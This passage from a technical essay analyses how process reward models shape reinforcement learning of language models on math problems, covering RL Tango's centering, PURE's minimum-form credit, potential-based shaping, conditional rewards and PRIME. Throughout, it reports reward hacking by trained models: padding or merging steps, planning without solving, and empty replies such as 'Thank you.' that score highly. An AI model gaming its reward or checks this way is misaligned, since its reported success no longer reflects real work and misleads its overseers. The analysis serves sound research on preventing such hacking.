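The direction of the bias depends on the PRM's marks. If both solutions in the table consisted entirely of wrong steps, the mean would be −1/3 and the signs would reverse, so the four-step solution would get +2.83. Each extra step would then raise the advantage, which again encourages step inflation. The bias favors fewer steps only when correct steps outnumber wrong ones on average across the group's solutions, which is likely with a PRM that marks few steps wrong.

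Rahman and colleagues also describe a PRM behavior that would favor single steps even without the centering. When a solution arrived in one pair of tags, their PRM still divided the text into several parts to judge it, and it usually marked the first part correct. The model then received a positive advantage with a step count of one. The pen solution with the wrong percentage has a total of 0.5 when written as four steps, since three steps add 1/4 each and one subtracts 1/4. Written as one step, it would have a total of 1 if the mark depended only on the correct division at the start, because the wrong percentage would not lower the total.

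The two mechanisms should affect different problems. Centering has its strongest effect where nearly all the steps are correct, while hiding an error helps only where the solution contains one. Comparing step counts on solved and unsolved problems would help show which mechanism mattered more, but the published results don't include that breakdown.

The collapse may have done little harm to accuracy. Once a solution has only one step, its step reward is a single judgment of the whole text, or of its opening, and the verdict makes up the other 80% of the reward. Global Step-Reward would then be nearly the same as training on the verdict alone, and the reported accuracies are almost identical, 41.19% and 41.13%. But a run with an effective step penalty could have reached the same accuracy for other reasons, and, as with Selective Advantage, the researchers do not report whether the penalty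 was effective in the 41.19% run.

### Step counts in RL Tango

*RL Tango* reports no step counts over the course of training, so it is unclear whether the original method also shortened its solutions, as happened in the collapse under Global Step-Reward. The paper also has no run without the division by $K$, so there is no evidence for or against its claim that the division removes a length bias. It prints a 17-step solution, which had clearly not collapsed, but does not say at what point in training the model produced it.

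The centering has the same form as in the version that collapsed, so the bias toward fewer steps should be present, but with a much smaller weight. With GRPO, the weight on the step-based advantage starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001, a schedule the researchers chose to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. The ±2.83 in the table therefore contributes ±0.28 at first and ±0.003 at the end, compared with ±0.57 throughout in the collapsed version. In that version, the verdict contributes ±0.8 in a group where half the solutions pass. In a group where all of them pass, the verdict contributes nothing, so the step count determines the update.

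The collapsed version also had a fixed PRM, whereas the verifier in *RL Tango* kept learning from the model's latest solutions. This difference can matter. In an experiment in that paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to join together the last letters of the words in a list. The model finished below GRPO with the success reward alone when the verifier was frozen, and above it when the verifier was trained too. However, the frozen verifier had been trained only briefly, on the output format, so it was far weaker than the PRM that Rahman and colleagues used.

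The letter task's prompt requires exactly one step per word, which leaves the model no choice about the number of steps. Otherwise the task would have been a convenient place to look for step inflation or step reduction, because its step labels are known.

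## Crediting only the worst step: minimum-form credit assignment

When the reward is an average of step scores, a model can offset a bad step by writing more good ones. Cheng and colleagues prevent this by giving a solution no more credit than its lowest step score. They call the method PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning) and present it as a remedy for reward hacking in models trained on PRM scores.

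### The objective and the credit rule

PURE trains the model to maximize the expected value of the lowest step score:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1,\dots,r_K)\right].$$

The training algorithm also needs a return for each step. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, the return of step $k$ is

$$G_k=\begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } k\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } k>w.\end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led the model to write it. The steps after it get nothing because they did not lower the minimum further.

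This rule behaves differently on the two scales for step scores. PURE's scores run from −1 to +1, and a step above 0 counts as correct, according to *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, the page that accompanies the released scorer. A PRM from Qwen uses the 0-to-1 scale instead. The signed scale was one reason for using the minimum instead of the product. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier write-up of the project that a product can't handle negative scores and shrinks toward zero when a solution has many steps.

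The pen solution with the wrong percentage shows the difference from a sum.

| Step | Probability correct | Signed score | Summed return | Minimum-form return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 × 3 = $15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.30 | −0.20 |
| 20% of 15 is $5 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 15 − 5 = $10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under the sum, the wrong step has a positive return because the subtraction after it scores well. Minimum-form credit makes that return negative, but also gives the two correct steps before it the same negative return. A success reward likewise lowers the probability of every step in a wrong solution, and Cheng and colleagues consider this resemblance an advantage of PURE. But it means PURE discards much of the detail in the step scores. Clipping followed by differencing penalized only the wrong step in this solution.

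### Softmin

PURE does not pick out the minimum directly. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls, a method known as softmin:

$$r_k^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_k .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favor the worst step, and PURE sets it to 0.1. As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and the other scores become zero. Training then sums the transformed scores from each step onward, as it would with any rewards. These sums reproduce the credit rule, so the method is easy to add to existing code. For the pen solution, softmin with $T = 0.1$ gives returns within 0.001 of those in the table.

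The weights add up to 1, so the softmin total is a weighted average of the step scores. The paper does not discuss it, but the formula implies that an extra step raises the total whenever it scores above the current total, as with a plain mean. Softmin therefore rewards padding again, by an amount that depends on the scale and the temperature. Suppose a solution has one real step with a 0.5 probability of being correct, and the model adds filler steps at 0.9 each. On the signed scale, these scores are 0 and 0.8.

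| Scale and temperature | No filler | 4 filler steps | 50 filler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, $T=0.1$ | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.691 |
| −1 to +1, $T=0.1$ (PURE) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| −1 to +1, $T=1$ | 0 | 0.514 | 0.766 |

With PURE's settings, padding this solution barely raises its total. The signed scale doubles the gap between any two scores, which has the same effect on the weights as halving the temperature. Feeding 0-to-1 scores into the same code would give the result in the first row. The signed scale protects less against padding when the worst step is only slightly doubtful. If that step has a signed score of 0.6, fifty filler steps at 0.9 raise the total to 0.81.

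Cheng and colleagues tested three temperatures by training Qwen2.5-7B for 230 updates at each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. They concluded that 0.1 is best, but the evidence is weak. Two of the benchmarks are very small, with 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and 40 in AMC23. Four problems on these two tests account for most of the gap between 0.01 and 0.1. It is also unclear which rewards these runs used. The paper describes all three as using step scores plus some success rewards, but the five accuracies for 0.1 match those in the main results for step scores alone.

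The run at a temperature of 1 did as well as the run at 0.01, even though its weights are far from singling out the worst step. So the test provides no evidence that a closer approximation to the minimum trains a better model.

### The argument against summation

In their published abstract, Cheng and colleagues call summation the "primary cause" of reward hacking with PRMs. One reason they give is that solutions are ranked by their minimum step score, but the model is trained on the sum. They also argue that summed returns grow with the number of steps, which makes training unstable, and that summing rewards high-scoring steps even when the solution fails.

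They illustrate the last point with a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps, which they call "thinking", only plan the work, and the other six carry it out. The table gives the returns under each rule, along with the step scores, which follow from the differences between the returns printed in the paper. The paper's illustration uses a temperature of 1, so the last column gives the returns recalculated at 0.1, the value used in training.

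| Step | Signed score | Summed return | Softmin return, $T=1$ | Softmin return, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
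| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Summation makes the three planning steps more likely and all six working steps less likely, whereas minimum-form credit makes every step less likely. The paper also says that the largest reduction falls on the first incorrect step, the fifth. That is true at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the reduction is just as large for the planning steps.

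The model trained on summed step scores learned to plan without solving. When asked for the sum of 1/cos² 10°, 1/sin² 20° and 1/sin² 40°, which is 12, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, in which it recommended trigonometric identities but never calculated a value. Gao and colleagues printed similar headings from their collapsed run, but their model also added dozens of steps. Cheng and colleagues describe a change in the content of the steps and report no growth in their number, so their run is not evidence of padding. Their model raised its reward by leaving out steps that might score below zero.

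Minimum-form credit removes the reward for adding more planning steps, but a model can still gain by planning and then stopping. Stopping the nine-step solution after planning would have raised the sum from 2.54 to 2.71 and the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. Whether stopping there scores higher than a complete, correct solution depends on how the PRM scores the plan.

Summed returns are larger. In the example, the first step's return is 2.54 under the sum and −0.66 under PURE's softmin, about four times as large in magnitude. So the step scores in the summed runs had more influence over each update and more weight relative to the success reward, which is at most 1. The paper does not include a summed run with smaller weights on the step scores, which would show whether the collapse came from the size of the rewards or from adding them up.

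The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the researchers' own published training log, *Logs of PURE*. The two summed runs in the paper, one on step scores alone and one with success rewards on a tenth of the problems, both collapsed. The log describes a third summed run that had a known answer for all 8,000 problems. It trained stably and reached 51.2% on the five benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for minimum-form credit with the same answers. Summation therefore does not cause collapse on its own, and with enough known answers it did as well as the minimum.

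That result seems to conflict with the 2024 run by Gao and colleagues, which collapsed under summed scores although it had a success reward with a weight of 5 on every problem. One difference is that Gao and colleagues used scores from 0 to 1, so an extra step could never lower the total, whereas it can with the signed scores in PURE. The two projects also used different models, PRMs and training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't prove that the scale caused the different results.

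The log also shows that the summed run collapsed in two stages. Every metric changed sharply at update 30, and by update 80 the benchmark average had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Clear signs of reward hacking appear in the log at update 300, when the process reward had risen and the success reward had dropped to almost zero. The early fall may have been ordinary instability, and the model may have found an exploitable pattern only later.

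Later surveys state the claim less cautiously. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats minimum-form credit as having solved the problem of good steps offsetting bad ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) credits PURE with a theoretical analysis showing better-calibrated rewards, meaning scores that match how often steps are correct. PURE's analysis consists of the argument about the size of returns and the nine-step example, neither of which concerns calibration.

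### Where the rule credits the worse step

The credit rule can also work against its own objective, the minimum step score. This follows from the definition of the return, though the paper does not mention it. Suppose the first step of a two-step solution scores 0.9. If the second step scores 0.6, it is the worst step and its return is 0.6. If it scores 0.95, the first step is the worst and the second step's return is 0. The update therefore favors the weaker second step, even though the minimum is 0.6 with that step and 0.9 with the stronger one.

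Softmin reduces this reversal but does not remove it. At a temperature of 0.1, the second step's return is 0.57 if it scores 0.6 and 0.36 if it scores 0.95. Its return is highest at a score of about 0.72, so this part of the update pulls the model toward a mediocre step. The first step's return rises with the quality of the second, from 0.61 to 0.92, but that credit goes to text the model has already written.

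The signed scale limits the reversal to steps that the PRM rates as probably correct. A second step rated as wrong has a negative score and a negative return, below the 0 that a good step receives. On a 0-to-1 scale, the reversal would affect every step, including clear mistakes.

Subtracting 1 from every signed score would fix the reversal, because no score would then be positive. The scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 would become −0.1, −0.4 and −0.05. The weaker second step would have a return of −0.4, and the better second step would have a return of 0.

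A second cure works on any scale. Let $m_k$ be the lowest score among the first $k$ steps. Developers could reward the first step with its own score and every later step with $m_k-m_{k-1}$, the amount by which it lowers the minimum. The differences telescope, so the return of step $k$ is

$$m_K-m_{k-1}.$$

This is the lowest step score in the whole solution minus a number fixed before the model wrote step $k$. That number acts as a baseline, so the update follows the stated objective. In the example, the second step gets −0.3 if it scores 0.6 and 0 if it scores 0.95.

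Relying on a single score has two other weaknesses. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets no credit for the correction, because the mistake still has the lowest score. A longer solution also gives the PRM more chances to score a correct step too low. If the PRM gives 5% of correct steps a negative score, independently of one another, a correct ten-step solution has a 40% chance of a negative minimum, and a correct 25-step solution has a 72% chance.

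The demonstration in *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B* contains a scoring error. In the problem, neighbors put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, repaint a third of them white, and then add 18 more pink ones. There are now 24 more pink flamingos than white ones, but the solution miscounts the pink ones in its second step and answers 30. The PRM scores the four steps 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08, so the faulty second step counts as correct, and the third step, which repeats the wrong count, gets the lowest score. The sum is 1.00, the minimum is −0.06, and the softmin total at 0.1 is −0.02. Minimum-form credit handles this solution much better than the sum does, but it barely discourages the wrong answer.

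### Results on three models

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, sampling eight answers to each. Their main algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven. They trained each model separately under three rewards: step scores alone, the success reward alone, and step scores with a success reward on a randomly chosen tenth of the problems.

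The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC23) and a second average without AMC23.

| Model and benchmarks | Before training | Step scores alone | Success reward alone | Step scores + success reward on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all five | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without AMC23 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
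| Qwen2.5-7B, all five | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without AMC23 | 35.2 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all five | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without AMC23 | 31.9 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

The paper's headline figure is 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 5 points higher than with the success reward alone. AMC23 accounts for 4.5 of those 5 points, because the mixed run solved 33 of its 40 problems and the success-reward run solved 24. Without AMC23, the lead is about 0.6 points.

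The mixture looks better on the other two models. Excluding AMC23, it scores 3.5 points higher than the success reward alone on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and it is also ahead on most of the individual benchmarks. But the table shows one run per setting, and the paper reports the best saved checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline late in training.

Step scores alone did about as well as the success reward alone. The step-score runs used no correct answers during reinforcement learning, which is useful where nobody knows them, but they did depend on a PRM that needed a large set of human labels. The paper also reports that runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates as runs with the success reward to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500.

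Both summed runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, whereas the minimum-form runs remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the mixed one for all 500. With the mixed reward on Qwen2.5-7B, three other training algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results to RLOO for the first 150 updates, so the method doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

### The hacks that remained

Cheng and colleagues report three kinds of reward hacking: models planned without solving, wrote whole solutions as one step, or wrote almost nothing.

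The model learned to write one-step answers, by leaving out the blank lines that separate steps, because training subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from each step's reward. This penalizes answers with more steps. Suppose the other answers each have five steps and a softmin total of 0.5, so their average reward is 0.1 per step. An answer with the same total then has an advantage at its first step of 0.4 if it has one step, 0 if it has five and −0.5 if it has ten.

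The paper prints one such answer, to a problem about a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The median to the base is 30, but the model placed the triangle in coordinates that make one of the equal sides 32 instead of 34 and got √545, about 23.3. The whole solution is one step, so the PRM could not score the faulty line separately.

To fix this, the researchers gave every token the same baseline, so the number of steps no longer matters. They divide the group's summed token returns by the maximum answer length, 8,192 tokens, instead of the actual length. A 500-token answer with an average return of 0.5 contributes only about 0.03 to the baseline. With a baseline this small, almost any answer whose worst step scores above zero gets a positive advantage, however it compares with the rest of its group.

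Minimum-form credit assignment helps to explain the empty and irrelevant replies that were the most common hack when models trained on step scores alone. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the success reward fell sharply at update 270 while the process reward rose. A reply such as "Thank you." contains no step that the PRM can mark wrong, so its minimum score is high, and because the baseline is tiny, its advantage is nearly the whole score. The minimum-form rule favors such a reply more than a sum would, because a full solution gets credit only for its worst step.

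The hack appeared in every run that trained on step scores alone, and Cheng and colleagues call it inevitable with current PRMs. They attribute it to the PRM reading from left to right, but their labels may also contribute. Like Lightman and colleagues, they counted neutral steps as positive, which taught the PRM to accept harmless remarks. They propose using PRMs that write out their judgments, or a PRM that keeps learning from the model's latest answers.

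### A rerun with different scorers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from the Swiss university EPFL, tested PURE's code on the same three models with three random seeds. It compared two PRMs, both trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The supervised one learned from the human labels. The unsupervised one learned from the same solutions without labels, using the probabilities that the starting model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

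With the supervised PRM, minimum-form credit failed much sooner than in the original study. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, compared with 270 in the earlier run, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed after several hundred. The models produced empty or extremely short replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Any complete solution with a step below 0.65 would have earned less. Adding a success reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent collapse in any of the three models, and the smallest collapsed earlier with it than without it.

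The two studies differ in learning rate as well as in PRM. The rerun used $10^{-6}$ throughout, twice the rate that Cheng and colleagues chose for training on step scores alone. The higher rate could explain an earlier collapse, but probably not one more than five times as early.

The unsupervised PRM gave better results. Both Qwen2.5-Math models finished all 532 updates trained on its step scores alone, with no sign of reward hacking. This PRM also reads from left to right, so reading in that direction doesn't inevitably lead to empty replies, at least over a run of that length. Qwen2.5-7B, however, began hacking the PRM at about update 100. When asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly wrote down the two cases and stopped without finding the sum.

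The next table compares the two studies on the three benchmarks they share: MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The rerun's figures are for the unsupervised PRM, and its figures for Qwen2.5-7B with step scores include checkpoints from before the collapse.

| Model | Study | Success reward alone | Step scores alone | Step scores + success reward on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 52.7 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
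| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | EPFL rerun | 52.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 49.1 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | EPFL rerun | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Cheng and colleagues | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | EPFL rerun | 43.2 | 47.3 | 47.2 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both studies found that step scores alone beat the success reward by about 2 points, and that adding the success reward to the step scores gained nothing. On the other two models, Cheng and colleagues found that adding it gained more than 2 points, but the rerun did not reproduce this. In the rerun, step scores beat the success reward by the widest margin on the smallest model, at about 4 points.

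The EPFL researchers then tested whether the unsupervised PRM resisted empty replies because of its training method or because of the judgments it had learned. They trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but replaced the human labels with the unsupervised PRM's own. Qwen2.5-7B did not produce empty replies when trained on this PRM's scores, so the researchers traced the weakness mainly to the labels. The model instead learned a different hack, which was to write its whole solution as one step. For example, when asked for the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1, it solved the problem correctly and checked n = 4 and n = 5, all in a single unbroken step.

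## Rewards whose total does not depend on where steps are cut

Step splitting and step reduction both move the boundaries between steps, and both pay because the total reward depends on where the boundaries fall. Some rewards lack this dependence. If a model cuts a step in two, the rewards of the two parts add up to the reward of the uncut step. With $R(a,b)$ as the reward for the text between positions $a$ and $b$, the requirement for a cut at $b$ is

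$$R(a,c)=R(a,b)+R(b,c).$$

Ordinary step scores fail this requirement. The first step of the pen solution scores 0.95, so its three pieces in manipulation B should add up to 0.95, but each scores 0.95, for a total of 2.85. Even a perfect PRM's scores fail, as the pen example showed earlier. Logarithms of ordinary scores also fail, since the uncut step gets −0.051 and the three pieces total −0.154.

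For any reward that meets the requirement, let $\Phi(b)=R(0,b)$ be the reward for everything up to position $b$. Then $R(a,b)=\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)$, so each step earns the change in $\Phi$. Researchers call $\Phi$ a potential, and it depends only on the text so far. The changes add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, however many steps lie between.

A reward whose total does not depend on where steps are cut can still encourage padding. For example, a reward of 0.01 per word gives the same total however the steps are cut, but it also rewards every word of filler. With the logarithm of an ordinary step score, filler never raises the total, but splitting a step changes it. A model also cannot move a step boundary without changing the text, because a line break or "Step 3:" consists of tokens. The incentive to split disappears only if those tokens leave the potential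 unchanged.

### Potential-based shaping

In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose each lap brings the bicycle 10 meters closer and then takes it 10 meters back. If each meter of approach adds 1 to the reward and retreat subtracts nothing, every lap adds 10, so the total grows as long as the agent keeps circling. Subtracting 1 for each meter of retreat makes the total reward for a lap zero.

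Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this remedy into a theorem. Zhang and colleagues state it as follows. Take a task that pays a reward $R_t$ for the action at step $t$, choose any potential $\Phi$ over its states, and pay instead

$$R'_t=R_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before that action, which for a language model is the question plus the steps so far, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Any behavior that is best under the new rewards is also best under the old ones. The proof rests on telescoping. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

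$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The question alone determines $\Phi(s_0)$, so the model cannot influence it. The other term depends on how the episode ends. The guarantee requires that term to be zero, so developers set the potential of a finished episode to zero.

If the final potential is set to zero, the potential can be a poor estimate without changing which behavior is best. Otherwise, the last estimate stays in the reward, and a model can gain by ending on text that the scorer overrates or by stopping where the estimate peaks. Discounting also makes the reward depend on length. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a final potential of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the reward after 10 steps and 0.54 after 50, which favors short solutions. A negative final potential, such as a log-probability of −1, subtracts 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.61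 after 50, which favors long ones.

The safe version sets the final potential to zero. If there is also no discount, the return from any point is the success reward minus the potential at that point, so the estimate serves only as a baseline. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* used a PRM this way, with almost no effect on accuracy. Most language-model versions keep the final estimate instead of setting it to zero, partly because their developers want to train on problems whose answers nobody has checked.

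### Four versions for language models

The four formulas below use different potentials. Delta takes differences in the opposite direction, so its total keeps the first step's score rather than the last step's.

| Method | Reward | Total for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards | $V_k-V_{k-1}$ for step $k$ | $V_K-V_0$ |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | $\ln(1-h_k)$ for step $k$ | $\ln\prod_k(1-h_k)$ |
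| Implicit process rewards | $\beta\ln\dfrac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$ for token $t$ | $\beta\ln\dfrac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ |
| High-water mark | $\max(\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j,\,0)$ for step $k$ | $\max_k \ell_k-\ell_0$ |

$V_k$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step $k$. $h_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. $\pi_\phi$ is a language model trained as a scorer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model in training gives to the known answer after step $k$.

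Suppose the model starts the pen problem with a 50% chance of success. Two correct steps raise it to 60% and then 70%, the step with the wrong percentage lowers it to 10%, and the last step leaves it at 5%. The corrected solution ends at 95%. For the high-water mark, suppose $\ell$ goes from −2.0 to −1.6, −1.2, −2.5 and −3.0 in the wrong solution and ends at −0.1 in the corrected one. The next table gives the totals if the scorer recognizes filler and merged mistakes. Totals can be compared only within a column.

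| Version | Progress | Conditional | Implicit | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | −0.45 | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.8 |
| Correct the mistake | +0.45 | −0.05 | +2.94 | 1.9 |
| A. Append four filler steps | −0.45 | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.8 |
| B. Split step 1 into three | −0.45 | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.8 |
| C. Merge steps 2 to 4 | −0.45 | −3.00 | −2.94 | 0.4 |
| D. Write one irrelevant line | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

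Padding a solution or splitting its steps adds no reward under any of the four methods. Giving up (D) earns more than the wrong solution under every method except the high-water mark, because a harmless line does not lower the estimate. Under the conditional scores, giving up also earns more than the corrected solution. Setting the final potential to zero and adding the success reward would fix this, but only for questions with known answers.

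### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding each step by the change in expected success. Of the four methods, this one follows the bicycle remedy most directly, because a mistake reduces the reward by as much as it reduces the chance of success, and a repair earns back no more than that.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success after it, rather than for the change in that chance, makes the total depend on where steps are cut. Under this rule, the original pen solution would score 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.45. Splitting its first step into pieces that end at 53%, 56% and 60% would raise the total to 2.54. *ProcessThinker* (2026) used this kind of reward to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also takes images and video, scoring each step by the success rate of continuations sampled from it. Accuracy improved on four video-reasoning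 benchmarks, but the researchers list sensitivity to step segmentation as one source of noise in the reward.

Measuring the chance of success by sampling also takes a lot of computation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues, whose own method avoids this sampling, estimate that it needs about ten times as many solutions per step as training on whole answers.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the conditional scores $1-h_k$ is the probability that the solution never goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of this product as the potential. If the scores were exact conditional probabilities, splitting a step would not change the total reward, because the chance that a step is right equals the chance that its first half is right times the chance that its second half is right given the first.

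The total has the same form as the log of the product of ordinary step scores, but Zhang and colleagues train the scorer differently. For a correct solution, their loss pushes the whole product toward 1. For a wrong one, it pushes the product toward 0 and concentrates the probability of error on the step labelled as the first mistake. As a result, long, correct solutions are no longer penalized for every step. Under ordinary scores, the correct 25-step solution described earlier had a log total of −1.28. If the new scorer rates the whole solution 90% likely to be right, its 25 scores average about 0.996 and the total is −0.11.

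Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems, with four answers to each and no success reward. They tracked answer length and a repeat score, the share of two- or three-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one. With ordinary PRM scores, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and almost entirely repetitive. One answer to a problem on arithmetic sequences began sensibly, then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms:" many times and ended in fragments such as "Let9". With the conditional scores, length and repetition stayed under control.

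Unlike ordinary scores, these are not positive, so the sign alone might explain the result. Two ablations address this, one using the logarithm of the ordinary PRM scores and the other using $1-h_k$ without the logarithm. The averages below come from the published accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward for each step | Average accuracy | Answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM score | 36.9% | Long and repetitive |
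| Logarithm of the PRM score | 35.3% | Length collapsed |
| Conditional score, no logarithm | 36.8% | Length collapsed |
| Logarithm of the conditional score | 48.5% | Stable |

The second row supports the argument for consistent scores. A penalty on every step drives the model toward short answers unless the penalties reflect the whole answer's chance of success. The third row is harder to explain, since a positive reward per step should lengthen answers, and Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism. The two collapsed variants also have identical accuracies on four of the six benchmarks. Separately trained models would seldom match so closely, so these figures may come from checkpoints saved near the start of training.

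Training on the conditional scores also beat training on the success reward alone, which averaged 43.7%, but most of that lead comes from small tests. On AIME 2024, the gap is four of 30 problems. On the three larger benchmarks, training on the conditional scores averaged 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for the success reward alone.

Like the log of the product, the formula still gives an empty answer the highest total. The conditional run did not collapse that way, but it tested only one model. Phrases such as "let's check" and "wait" became more frequent during that run, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as better reasoning because accuracy also rose. But a harmless remark barely lowers the total under these scores, and phrase counts cannot show whether the model was actually checking its work.

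The experiments also did not directly test whether the total depends on where steps are cut. Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer on steps that end at a single line break, then split the answers at double line breaks in reinforcement learning. Exact conditional probabilities would give the same total under both rules. Comparing the trained scorer's totals for the same answers under each rule would show how much they differ.

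### Implicit process rewards

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which scores tokens instead of steps. It rewards each token according to how much likelier the token is under a trained scorer than under the reference model. The token rewards add up to one log-ratio for the whole answer, so moving a step boundary without changing the words cannot change the total. Training fits that total to the answer's correctness. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step labels did not improve a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right.

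Extra words can raise the total even when the placement of step boundaries cannot. PRIME multiplies each token's log-probability ratio between the scorer and the reference by $\beta=0.05$. If a model adds four filler lines of ten tokens, and each token is 20% more likely under the scorer than under the reference, the filler adds 40 × 0.05 × ln 1.2, or about 0.36, to the reward. A correct answer adds 1. Phrases common in correct solutions could add this much filler reward whether or not they help.

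PRIME defends against this by retraining the scorer on the model's latest answers after every batch. If wrong answers start to contain the filler, the scorer learns that filler does not predict correct answers. Cui and colleagues claim that this largely prevents reward hacking. Their evidence in the main paper is the scorer's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones, which declined steadily when the scorer was frozen and rose when it was updated. They do not report step counts or repetition there, so this evidence does not show what the model wrote.

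The baseline reintroduces length in another way. Cui and colleagues subtract a baseline from every token's reward before summing, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes it out as the mean reward per token in the other answers. If answer $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and total reward $r(y^{(i)})$, and the others average $b$ per token, the process advantage at its first token is

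$$r(y^{(i)})-n_i\,b.$$

On a problem the model usually fails, $b$ is negative. Suppose the other answers each have 200 tokens and a total of −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance of being right according to the scorer. Then $b$ is −0.004, and 100 neutral tokens raise an answer's advantage by 0.4. On a problem the model usually solves, $b$ is positive and neutral tokens lower the advantage. The effect weakens as all the answers grow, because neutral tokens pull the average toward zero. PRIME also drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, which removes the most extreme cases. Centering made *RL Tango*'s reward favor one-step answers in the same way, but with steps instead of tokens.

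PRIME does improve accuracy. After 240 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the success reward alone. Another of its experiments helps to locate the source of the gain. Let $v_t$ be the sum of token rewards before token $t$, $v_{\mathrm{end}}$ the sum for the whole answer, and $C$ the success reward. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the same scorer:

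$$A_t=C-v_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_t=C+v_{\mathrm{end}}-v_t.$$

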